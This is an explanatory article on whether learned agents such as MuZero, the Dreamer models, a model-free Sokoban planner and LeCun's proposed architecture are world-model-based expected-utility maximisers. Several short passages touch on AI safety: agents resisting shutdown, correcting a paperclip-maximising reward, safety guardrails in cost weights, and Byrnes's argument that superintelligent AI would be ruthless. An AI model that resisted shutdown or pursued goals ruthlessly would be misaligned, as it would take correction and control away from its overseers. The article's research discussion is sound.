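Gemma 3 was trained on text and images, with far more data and computation than the world model. The world model was still a better starting point, which suggests that learning to predict video also taught it things useful for acting. Practice in the world model then helped most with the hardest items. When Dreamer 4 did find a diamond, it took 20.7 minutes on average, about as long as an experienced person.

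People supplied much of the long-term plan, though. Dreamer 4 had learned how to carry out each task but not what order to do them in. It followed a fixed list of 25 instructions, from collecting logs to mining diamonds. The imitation agent built from the world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9 per cent of games with such instructions, but a version trained without tasks did so in 0.1 per cent.

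Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model by letting a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. Inside the best rival model, the player completed five, and the model sometimes filled the scene with structures the player hadn't built.

The model trained on all the video but had records of the actions for only 100 hours of it. This still gave it most or all of the benefit of having every action, depending on the measure of accuracy. Developers could therefore teach such models a great deal from ordinary web video, which has no record of key presses or muscle movements.

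### Direct and amortised optimisation

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture, Millidge predicts how advanced AI will behave by distinguishing direct optimisation, which searches afresh for each choice, from amortised optimisation, which relies on earlier training. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation. A program that plays from a trained policy has to learn from millions of games, but can then choose each move with very little computation.

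With unlimited computation, the direct optimiser would find the best move. The amortised one would have a perfect statistical summary of the solutions in its training data, but those solutions might not include the best move. Millidge therefore expects that a direct optimiser could behave quite differently from before, while an amortised one would stay closer to its past behaviour and improve more gradually. So for safety, the goal matters most in a direct optimiser, while the training data also matter in an amortised one.

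MuZero is a hybrid, since its search relies on a trained policy and value function. DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 are amortised when they act, meaning that a trained policy chooses each action without search. Dreamer 4 shows that an amortised agent can go beyond the examples it imitates. It found no diamonds in 1,000 games before it practised in its world model, and seven afterwards. An amortised agent's limits therefore depend on what its world model can simulate as well as on its training data.

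Millidge thinks advanced AI will most likely be a hybrid that is mostly amortised, because this saves so much computation and people seem to work the same way, though he says he is highly uncertain. People switch between habit and planning depending on how new or difficult a task is, and Yann LeCun's proposed design includes both modes. MuZero, by contrast, runs the same number of simulations for easy moves and hard ones. A network may also learn to search internally without a built-in world model, so you can't always tell from an agent's design whether it plans.

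### The cost of a goal that can be swapped

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence and goals can vary independently. People often picture an agent like AIXI, whose goal a designer can replace. Millidge argues that building and running such an agent takes a lot of computation.

When MuZero plays Atari, searching takes roughly 50 times as much computation per decision as acting from its policy alone. To act from its policy, it encodes the situation and evaluates it once. Search adds up to 50 imagined steps, each of which needs another pass through its networks. The longest Atari games last 108,000 frames, and MuZero makes a decision every four frames, so it makes 27,000 decisions. These take about 27,000 passes without search and about 1.4 million with it.

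Fifty steps are enough only because the policy and value function guide the search, and both come from training on the current reward. If the goal changed, the policy and value function would misdirect the search. A planner with only a world model and a new goal would have to search through far more action sequences. DreamerV3 has 25 actions in Minecraft, so there are about 2 × 10^22 possible sequences of 16 actions, which cover less than a second of play.

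Whether training a policy saves computation overall depends on how often the goal changes. Suppose that training takes as much computation as 500 million passes, and the trained policy saves 50 passes per decision. The savings match the computation used in training after 10 million decisions, or about 12 days at 10 decisions per second. A factory robot that always does the same job would easily reach that point, but an assistant that gets a new goal every morning would need a new policy long before then.

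The systems in this section also differ in how much of their training would survive a change of goal:

| System | What the world model predicts | How the agent acts | What a new goal would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward, value and policy | Search guided by a trained policy | Probably retraining the whole model |
| DreamerV3 | Images, reward and whether the episode continues | Trained policy | A new reward predictor, actor and critic |
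| Dreamer 4 | Video | Trained policy that takes the task as an input | Nothing for the 20 trained tasks, new training for others |

If a game began to give points for catching clouds, MuZero might have to learn almost from the beginning, even though it plans. Its hidden state might contain no information about clouds, and search could not recover it. DreamerV3's model would be more likely to have kept that information because it has learned to reconstruct the whole image. Its actor could then learn to catch clouds using trajectories generated by the model.

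Dreamer 4's policy also takes the current task as an input, so it can switch between mining iron and making a pickaxe without search or retraining. This works only for goals covered in training. Still, an agent trained on a very wide range of goals could be quite flexible without a fully separate planner. Millidge's argument therefore applies most strongly to goals unlike any in an agent's training.

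### In what sense these agents maximise reward

MuZero comes closest to explicitly maximising expected reward. Like Monte Carlo AIXI, it would converge on the best policy according to its model if it could run unlimited simulations. Turner's argument against reward-seeking therefore has little force for either of them. But MuZero's observations and actions are all inside one game. It has no reason to acquire money or prevent someone from switching it off, because its model represents neither.

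DreamerV3 trains its actor to maximise discounted return, but the actor doesn't compare returns when it acts. In familiar situations, it may behave as if it did. If diamonds stopped bringing a reward, it would keep collecting them until further training changed its policy, like the rat that kept pressing the lever for cheese it no longer wanted.

Dreamer 4 is further from the ideal. Its training considers only whether an imagined outcome was better or worse than expected, so an outcome that beats expectations by 0.01 counts the same as one that beats them by 10. Expected utility depends on the size of these differences, as the umbrella example showed, so this training won't necessarily produce the policy with the highest expected reward. The penalty for moving away from human behaviour also prevents the agent from pursuing reward alone.

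### Model errors, narrow worlds and hand-written rewards

Small errors in a world model can build up over a long imagined future. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and one mistake spoils everything after it. After 16 steps, 85 per cent of imagined futures are still correct. After 200 steps, or 10 seconds of Minecraft, only 13 per cent are. DreamerV3 limits the problem by imagining short futures and using the critic to estimate the rest, so beyond those short futures it depends on the critic's accuracy.

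Dreamer 4's world model can draw on only the last 9.6 seconds of play. It also sometimes gets the player's inventory wrong or changes the items in it over time. Both are serious weaknesses in a game where the player has to collect materials and use them minutes later.

A policy trained inside a model may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. A world model trained mostly on successful play might predict success too easily. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained Dreamer 4's video predictions on an ordinary sample of play, though they used a sample with more successes for imitation. They also hid the current task from the world model, so its predictions depend on the agent's actions but not on its goal.

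All these agents work only in narrow domains. DreamerV3 uses the same settings for every benchmark task but trains a separate agent for each one, so what one agent learns in a maze doesn't help another in Minecraft. Dreamer 4's agent learned 20 tasks, all in the same game. MuZero's dynamics network predicts a single result for each action, which makes it poorly suited to environments with a lot of randomness. MuZero also doesn't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

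People also chose what to reward in each of these experiments. Games make this easy because they keep score and record when a player picks up an item. Businesses and research programmes rarely provide such clear signals, and the results of a decision may take months to appear. An agent for this kind of work would need a reward that covered the whole project, or a way to set useful intermediate goals for itself. Hafner and colleagues list discovering such goals automatically as future work for Dreamer.

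## Model-free training that produced planning: a Sokoban player and a theorem

MuZero and Dreamer have world models because their designers built them in as separate parts. But a network can also learn to plan when its designers give it no model and train it only on reward. The best-studied example plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers have found its planned moves inside the network and changed its behaviour by editing them. A 2025 theorem shows that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, however its designers trained it. An agent trained by a "model-free" method may therefore still have learned a model.

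### Why Sokoban needs foresight

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level can't be solved if that corner isn't a target.

The reward can encourage short-sighted play. In the usual set-up, the agent gets 1 for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, minus a small penalty for every step. Suppose the nearest target is in a doorway that the other three boxes have to pass through. Pushing the first box onto it earns 1 immediately. But if the agent can't push the box off again, it loses the chance to earn another 13, which is 3 for the other boxes and 10 for finishing the level.

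Memorising solutions doesn't help much, because a program generates the levels and researchers test agents on levels that aren't among the 900,000 in the training set. There is also no known fast method that solves every Sokoban puzzle.

### An agent with no model

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used an ordinary actor-critic method to train a network to play Sokoban. They did not train it to predict the next board or give it a separate search procedure. The network, called DRC, has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. It updates this memory three times before every move and carries it over to the next move.

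After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty. An earlier agent that used an explicit model to simulate possible futures solved 84 per cent. DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5 per cent on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to think. To test the last, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which would not help an agent that only looked up stored responses. The agent then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels.

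A built-in search still solved more levels when given enough time. A larger version of the network solved 80 per cent of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes of computing, while a tree search guided by a smaller version solved 94 per cent but took 10 hours.

### Finding the plan

Behaviour like this could also come from elaborate rules of thumb, so two teams trained their own copies of DRC and examined the memory. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked, for every square on the board, from which direction the agent will next step onto it and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never".

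They let the agent play thousands of levels to the end, which gave them the true answers, then trained probes to predict these answers from the agent's memory at earlier moments. For each possible answer, a probe multiplies the 32 numbers stored for a square by 32 weights and adds up the results, then predicts the answer with the highest total. A model this simple can't work out a Sokoban solution by itself, so if it predicts well, the network has probably already done that computation. Probes given the board instead of the memory did much worse.

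When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested similar probes on hard levels. Their probe for box movements predicted more than 90 per cent of moves 50 steps before they happened.

### Changing the plan

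A probe can find information that the network never uses. Both teams therefore edited the memory to see whether the agent's behaviour would change.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. In the agent's memory, they added the probe's pattern for "never" at the squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. If the memory holds a plan that the agent follows, the agent should now take the long route and still solve the level. Taufeeque and colleagues made more precise edits to individual moves on standard hard levels.

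| Planned move that the researchers edited | Levels | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | Specially built | 98.8% |
| Box's route | Specially built | 80.6% |
| Direction of a box | Hard | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | Hard | 7.1% |

The figures for the specially built levels come from editing the last of the network's three layers. Random edits of similar size worked 27.8 per cent of the time for the agent's route and 4.1 per cent of the time for the box's.

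The results for hard levels are lower partly because many of the edits called for bad moves. The network often ignored edits that would have pushed a box where it could never reach a target. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the success rate rose to 82.5 per cent for box directions but only to 20.7 per cent for the agent's own direction. The plan therefore seems to consist mainly of routes for the boxes, and on hard levels the agent's own steps mostly follow from those.

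When the researchers stopped making an edit that led to a worse plan, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The plan improves as the network computes. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave its network 15 extra updates, and the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate. In copies of the agent saved at different points in training, extra time began to help reliably only once probes could find a well-formed plan in the agent's memory.

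The extra time mostly prevents early mistakes. On levels that the agent solved only after waiting six steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too soon when it did not wait.

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. They argue that training had taught it to do this to gain time to plan. Most circles began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was least complete, and the plan improved about 60 per cent faster during circles than at other times. Making the agent wait for six steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles. They also trained a version that was penalised less for standing still than for moving, and it stood still instead of making many of its circles.

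The agent seems to have learned, from reward alone, to put off moves it can't undo until it has a better plan, though some of its circles may be accidents.

### Is this search?

A rat acts from habit when it presses a lever because doing so used to bring cheese. The Sokoban agent clearly does more than this, since it works out a new route for each new level and revises the route as it goes. It is harder to say whether the agent searches.

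Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several complete or partial plans, predicting how each would turn out and choosing the one with the highest value. They found strong evidence of a plan, but little evidence of search in this sense. They looked for but didn't find a representation of how good each plan was. The levels on which the network needed the most thinking time also weren't those on which a standard search algorithm had to examine the most positions. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't explicitly compare plans. Bush and colleagues are more willing to call the process search. They show examples in which the network plans an obvious route, finds it blocked and replaces it with a longer one. They think the process resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

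*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how this happens by partly reverse-engineering the network. Parts of the network's memory hold future moves. The connections between them encode how each action changes a position, so a planned move to the right extends to the next square on the right. The network extends routes this way from both ends until they meet. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, which lets another route take over.

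The network has learned where each action leads, which is part of a world model. It can also reject plans that won't work. This is closer to repairing a plan than to ranking many finished plans by value, as MuZero does. Nobody has shown that the network uses its critic's estimates to choose between plans, as an explicit maximiser would.

This also complicates Millidge's distinction between direct and amortised optimisation. DRC is amortised, since training fixed all its connections in advance, but those connections encode a method for planning. The method is specialised, because the network's only input is the board, so nobody can give it a new goal without retraining it.

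The network's planning also has a limited range. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted it to larger boards without retraining it. The adapted network solved 64 of 484 levels that were both wider and taller than its training levels. On long zigzag corridors, it solved every level up to 15 squares wide and failed at 16 or more, however much computation time it had.

The memory's design probably made planning easier to learn, because Sokoban's rules are local and each square of the board has its own place in the memory. An agent with a similar memory that wasn't laid out like the board solved only 74 per cent of ordinary levels. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unclear whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

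### A theorem about general agents

Experiments on one game can't show whether capable agents in general need a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that they don't. In his view the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps sensing and reacting to it can behave intelligently without an internal representation.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that this is wrong for one kind of agent. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. In a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model here is a set of estimates of those probabilities.

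The agent receives a goal and then acts. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned, and doesn't require it to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.

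### Reading a model from the agent's choices

In the proof, the agent is given a series of bets. Suppose a sticky door opens half the time when a robot pushes it, and an observer wants to work out this probability from the robot's behaviour. The observer gives the robot the goal of either ringing a bell and then having the door open at most 20 times in 50 pushes, or flashing a lamp and then having it open more than 20 times in 50 pushes.

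The robot has to ring the bell or flash the lamp before its first push, and can't influence the door after that. The door has a 90 per cent chance of opening more than 20 times, so a perfect agent flashes the lamp. The observer then raises the threshold one step at a time. At 24, the lamp is still the better choice, with a 56 per cent chance of being right. At 25, the bell is better, with the same chance. The robot's choice switches at 25, so the observer estimates the probability that a push opens the door as 25/50 = 0.5.

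The observer can recover a model of the whole environment by repeating this for every state, action and possible next state. The observer does not need to see the door open or look inside the robot.

The estimate p̂ differs from the true probability p by at most:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The formula comes from how much the number of openings varies by chance. In N pushes, the door opens Np times on average, with a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). For 50 pushes and p = 0.5, these are 25 and about 3.5. A standard inequality shows that the agent must switch within one standard deviation of the average if δ is 0, and within a wider range if δ is larger. Dividing the maximum distance from the average by N gives the maximum error in the probability. Each push counts as two subgoals, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for the outcome, and the bell or lamp adds one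 more overall. A goal with 50 pushes therefore has depth 101. With δ = 0, the error is at most √(0.5/100) ≈ 0.07.

This bound is looser than necessary for a perfect agent, which switches at the median number of openings. The median is always within one of the average, so the error is at most 1/50 = 0.02. But the formula also covers imperfect agents. The table gives the largest possible error when p is 0.5.

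| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An agent with δ = 0.9 needs only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but it must still know the probability to within 0.07 at a depth of 1,001, because a bad bet becomes almost hopeless over many attempts. The chance that the door will open more than 300 times in 500 pushes is less than 1 in 100,000, so an agent that bets on this will fail to meet even that low standard.

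But suppose the door opens on 1 per cent of pushes, while in the robot's model of the world it is permanently jammed shut. In 50 pushes, the door will most likely never open, since 0.99^50 is about 0.61. A perfect agent will therefore bet on "at most 0" openings, as it would if the door could never open. Agents can thus be very good at goals of this depth without knowing about events that happen once in a hundred attempts.

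### Agents that can do without a model

The theorem is uninformative for goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues prove separately that agents whose goals concern only the next state need no world model. They only need to know which action is best. If the left door is more likely to open than the right one, the agent should push the left door, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.51 and 0.50. Its choices therefore put no useful limit on any single probability.

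An agent with a single long-term goal is an intermediate case. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much the best policy for one reward reveals about the environment. They start by assuming that all possible environments are equally likely. With s states and m actions, there are m^s policies that assign one action to each state. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one of these policies is best into one where another is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of environments, so learning which one is best provides exactly s × log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

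For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, far too few to specify a full model of the same environment, which contains 1,900 independent probabilities. This helps explain how an agent like AIQI can approach the best return for one reward without a world model, while an agent that has to handle many different goals must learn one.

Brooks's view also holds up better when an agent can correct its mistakes, as a robot steering around furniture often can by looking again. In the proof, the agent has to commit before it sees any outcome, and in Sokoban a wrong push can lose the level. Both agents have to predict what will happen because they can't wait and react.

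### Competence at very many goals

Under the theorem, an observer who uses 50 attempts and every threshold from 0 to 50 must offer the agent 102,000 bets to recover every probability in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The formal statement of each bet lists every possible order of successes and failures, and 50 attempts have 2^50 possible orders, or about 10^15. Harwood and colleagues call this class of goals unnatural, and few people would want an AI system to pursue such goals.

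But an experiment suggests that an agent doesn't have to meet the standard on every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The observer's method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The environment was very small, though, and the agents did well on average.

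In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) turns this into a theorem about average performance, which also covers agents that choose partly at random. Suppose one side of a bet wins 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. An agent that always picks the less likely side loses two-thirds of the wins it could have had. An agent whose average loss on such bets is only 10 per cent can be picking that side at most 15 per cent of the time. But if the chances are 51 and 49 per cent, always picking the less likely side loses only 4 per cent, so good performance doesn't show that the agent can tell which side is more likely.

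The weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee. With 50 attempts and an average loss of 10 per cent, Nayebi's general bound on the average error is about 0.39 at best, plus a term that shrinks as the number of attempts grows. If an agent kept its loss within 10 per cent on every goal, the original theorem would bound the error at 0.07 for a probability of 0.5. Average performance may reveal much more in practice, as the experiment suggests, but nobody has proved that it must.

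### A model that the agent may not use

An agent could in principle pass all these tests with a giant table that lists the right first action for every bet. The theorem would still imply that the table contains a world model, because its entries together determine the probabilities, but the agent would never consult a model when choosing an action. Richens and colleagues accept this point, and prove only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model. They make no claim about whether the agent plans with it.

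The Sokoban experiments provide the missing kind of evidence, since editing the plan changed what the agent did. They cover only one small network and one goal. Nobody has to choose between the two approaches, but the theorem doesn't imply that some other agent plans or that a language model contains a world model. Either claim needs evidence from inside the system in question.

The theorem is nevertheless stronger than some earlier results that sound similar. The good regulator theorem of 1970 supposedly shows that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, but its definition of a model is so loose that a policy that always takes the same action can qualify. Savage's theorem derives beliefs that can be false, whereas Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds in the real environment.

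They also avoid the problem Levine raised about AIXI, that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a world model and a goal. In their set-up the observer chooses the agent's goal, and so can infer its world model from its behaviour. The method wouldn't work in this form if nobody knew the agent's goal. The theorem therefore supports the expectation that general agents will have world models, but it doesn't show what they will want or whether their wants will fit a utility function.

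### Hidden states and changed environments

Most agents outside simple games can't see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to such agents, as long as their goals are about the true state. The extension works because the bets only require the agent to judge which outcome is more likely, not to move around intelligently. The paper also shows that much simpler goals, each with only two subgoals, are enough.

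But the result can fail if the goals are about what the agent observes. In an environment where every state looks the same, the agent's actions don't affect whether it achieves such a goal, so its behaviour carries no information about the hidden probabilities.

Nayebi uses a different approach to show what such an agent must remember. Suppose two corridors look identical, but a sign at the entrance shows which one has an exit on the left. An agent that bets well on where the exit is must still have some trace of the sign in its memory when it reaches the end. In general, the agent's memory must distinguish pasts that lead to clearly different predictions, if the tests depend on the difference. This doesn't let an observer recover the environment's hidden workings, since different workings can produce the same observations.

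An agent may also have to cope with changes in its environment. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that adapts to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. This takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. For example, an agent can predict the weather from a barometer without knowing whether one affects the other. But if someone moves the needle by hand, the agent needs to know that the barometer doesn't cause the weather.

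In all these theorems, what an agent must know depends on which tasks it does well. An agent that runs a warehouse successfully under normal conditions must be able to predict what its success depends on, such as when deliveries will arrive. Its success doesn't show that it knows how a fire would spread.

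## LeCun's proposed design, and whether such an agent would be a maximiser

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published a design for an agent that would learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and use that knowledge to plan. The design combines a world model, a critic, trained habits and planning. The agent would rank plans by a single number, so the design is a good test case for whether a system of learned parts would also be an expected-utility maximiser.

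*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) starts from the fact that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems were still unreliable after millions of practice runs in simulators. LeCun thinks the teenager's advantage is a world model, which lets them predict that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast, without having to try it. He says almost all the ideas in his design come from other people, and that he is proposing a way to fit them together.

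### The parts of the agent

- Perception turns sensor readings into a set of numbers that describes the current state of the world.
- The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts which states would follow from a series of actions.
- The intrinsic cost is a number for how bad a state is for the agent. Its designers write it, and training never changes it. A robot's might cover collisions, overheating and low battery. LeCun also suggests curiosity, enjoyment of human company and discomfort at human pain.
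- The critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost of later states. It is a value function with the sign reversed.
- The actor proposes actions.
- The short-term memory stores states and their costs, and the critic trains on these records.
- The configurator adjusts the other parts to suit the current task.

The world model learns by self-supervised prediction, but it doesn't predict every detail of the next image. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate what nearby cars will do but not where each leaf on the roadside trees will be. LeCun's proposed network, JEPA, converts the present and later scenes into short descriptions and predicts the later description from the earlier one.

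If the network were trained only to predict accurately, it could give every scene the same description, which would make its predictions perfect but useless. It is therefore also trained to keep as much information about each scene as possible in its description. An extra input represents what can't be known from the present, such as whether an approaching car will stop, and different values of this input produce different predicted futures. These descriptions should keep more information than MuZero's hidden state, without the network reconstructing whole images as DreamerV3 does.

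LeCun proposes stacking several such models. When a cook makes crêpes, the top level might predict that the cook will mix the batter and then fry it, while the bottom level predicts the path of the cook's hands over the next second. An "action" at the top level, such as getting the batter mixed, is a condition the level below must satisfy.

The total cost of a state s is a weighted sum:

C(s) = u₁ × IC₁(s) + … + u_k × IC_k(s) + v₁ × TC₁(s) + … + v_l × TC_l(s)

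Each IC is a term of the intrinsic cost, each TC is a term of the critic, and the configurator sets the weights u and v. LeCun wants the intrinsic terms to be permanent so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour, but the configurator can still change their weights. He warns that complicated changes to these weights could make the basic drives hard to control, including any that serve as safety guardrails, and suggests leaving most of the flexibility to the critic. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) compares the intrinsic cost to pain and hunger, and changes in the critic to the influence of culture and other people.

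### One decision, step by step

Suppose a household robot has to carry a cup of tea to someone in the garden. It can take a short route through a hall with a wet floor or a longer one round the outside of the house.

1. Perception registers the cup, the wet floor and the person in the garden.
2. The configurator sets the weights for this task. Here it gives energy use, delay and damage a weight of 1 each.
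3. The actor proposes going through the hall.
4. The world model imagines the results. The robot stays upright in nine futures out of ten and slips in the other.
5. The cost module adds up the costs. Staying upright costs 2 for energy and 1 for delay, a total of 3. Slipping adds 30 for damage, which makes 33. The average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 33 = 6.
6. The actor looks for a cheaper plan. The outside route costs 5 for energy and 2 for delay, with no risk of slipping, so its total is 7. The actor keeps the first plan.
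7. The robot takes the first step towards the hall, looks again and repeats the process. Its memory stores the states and costs for the critic to learn from.

The actor can improve a plan gradually, because the design lets it calculate how a small change to any action would change the predicted cost. It might find that walking more slowly across the wet patch lowers the average cost. Choosing between distinct options, such as the hall and the garden path, may require a search like MuZero's.

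LeCun calls this process Mode-2. In Mode-1, a policy picks an action directly from the current state, without using the world model or computing the cost. The policy learns by imitating the plans that Mode-2 produces, so after enough trips the robot can carry tea without planning. LeCun expects an agent to have only one world model, which would limit it to one difficult task at a time, although it could run several policies at once.

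Parts of the design are unfinished. If two things could happen at each step, a 20-step plan has more than a million possible futures, and the agent can examine only some of them. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part. It has to break a large task into subgoals, and he leaves open how it could learn to do this.

### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton give reward a much larger role. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that AI developers are running out of useful human data, and that a system can't discover new theorems or drugs just by imitating people. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work. It then generated 100 million more by reinforcement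 learning, using software that checks proofs, and achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

They expect future agents to learn continuously for months or years from the results of their actions, rather than from experts' opinions of proposed actions. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but someone who eats the cake knows more. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's heart rate, sleep and activity. The assistant could plan using a world model that predicts how these would change if it recommended a gym.

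Silver and Sutton want users to be able to direct such an agent, so they propose using a neural network to calculate its reward. The network would use heart rate, sleep and steps if a user wants to get fitter, or exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then adjust the network. They argue that this would let people correct a bad reward step by step. If an agent was making too many paperclips, they say, people's concern would change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. They admit that this is not guaranteed to work, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

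LeCun thinks reward is less important because a single number gives a system very little information about what it did right or wrong, while a prediction about the next scene can be wrong in thousands of informative ways. In his design, most of the learning goes into the world model. He also wants the agent to calculate its own cost from a fixed formula, so that it can predict how each action would affect that cost.

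Sutton has since proposed a more detailed design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop, such as walking until you reach the door. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Canadian research institute Amii, describes OaK as model-based reinforcement learning in which every part keeps learning and every learned weight has its own adjustable learning rate. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, OaK forms new abstractions in five steps. It creates a feature, sets itself the problem of achieving that feature, learns to solve the problem, learns a model of what the solution leads to, and plans with the model.

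For example, a robot might learn to represent whether a gate's latch is up. It practises lifting the latch, learns that the gate then swings open, and can afterwards treat "lift the latch" as a single step in a longer plan. This is one possible answer to LeCun's open question about subgoals. According to The Tech (2026), a student newspaper, Sutton argued in a lecture at MIT that the world is too big for designers to supply such abstractions in advance. A major obstacle, The Decoder reports, is that current networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new and gradually lose the ability to learn.

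People have built parts of these designs. In 2025, Meta researchers released V-JEPA 2, a JEPA model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It let a robot arm pick up and move objects by searching for actions whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. This is planning in LeCun's sense, but the system didn't need drives or a configurator because a person supplied the picture. OaK exists mainly as an outline from Sutton's talks, and NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* calls it a vision. Both men now have companies to pursue their ideas. LeCun is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*), and Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*).

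### Does minimising cost mean maximising utility?

If we define utility as minus the total cost, the plan with the lowest average cost also has the highest expected utility. The robot's hall route has an expected utility of −6, and the outside route has −7. The robot computes these numbers and acts on them, so in planning mode it explicitly maximises expected utility, at least among the plans it considers.

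But LeCun also suggests that the agent could avoid risk by minimising a combination of the average and the variance (the average squared distance from the average). The hall route has a variance of 81. If the robot adds 0.2 times the variance to each average, the hall scores 6 + 16.2 = 22.2 and the outside route still scores 7, so the robot goes outside. An expected-utility maximiser could make the same choice if it considered one large loss much worse than many small ones.

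This rule can also lead to choices that don't maximise any sensible utility function. Suppose a third route has a cost of 7 nine times out of ten, and a cost of only 1 when a neighbour has left a gate open. Its average cost is 6.4 and its variance is 3.24, so it scores 6.4 + 0.65 = 7.05. The robot therefore takes the outside route, which has a certain cost of 7. This is a dominated choice, because the third route is never worse and is sometimes much better. An agent that considers only the average cost avoids this mistake.

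The configurator is a more basic problem. If it halves the weight on energy, the hall has an average cost of 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 and the outside route has a cost of 2.5 + 2 = 4.5, so the robot's preference reverses. This is consistent if the configurator halves the weight because the battery is full, since a single utility function can take the battery into account. But the weights might depend on something irrelevant, such as how the user phrased the request. If they changed during the trip, the robot could set off for the garden path, turn back towards the hall and turn round again, wasting energy each time. The waste would add to its intrinsic cost, so training might gradually remove the habit, as we would expect from Bales's weaker version of the money-pump argument. LeCun doesn't describe the configurator's training in enough detail to tell whether it would.

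A robot with a badly trained critic may choose plans that are terrible by its designers' formula, but at any given moment it still chooses the plan with the lowest estimated cost. An imperfect critic is therefore a reason to doubt that the agent will pursue its intended goal, but not to doubt that it has a utility function. In its reactive mode, however, the agent doesn't compare costs at all, so it may keep taking a route from habit after the cost has changed.

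LeCun's agent could therefore be a maximiser in each decision it plans without being one over its lifetime. Its decisions will fit a single utility function only to the extent that the configurator, the critic and the habits keep promoting the same goals.

### Byrnes: imitation or consequentialism

Byrnes argues that such an agent would be dangerous whether or not it is a consistent maximiser. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he starts from what a superintelligent AI would have to achieve, such as founding a company and running it for years, or inventing a new branch of science. Random actions would almost never succeed, so something must explain how the AI finds actions that do. He thinks only two explanations work in practice.

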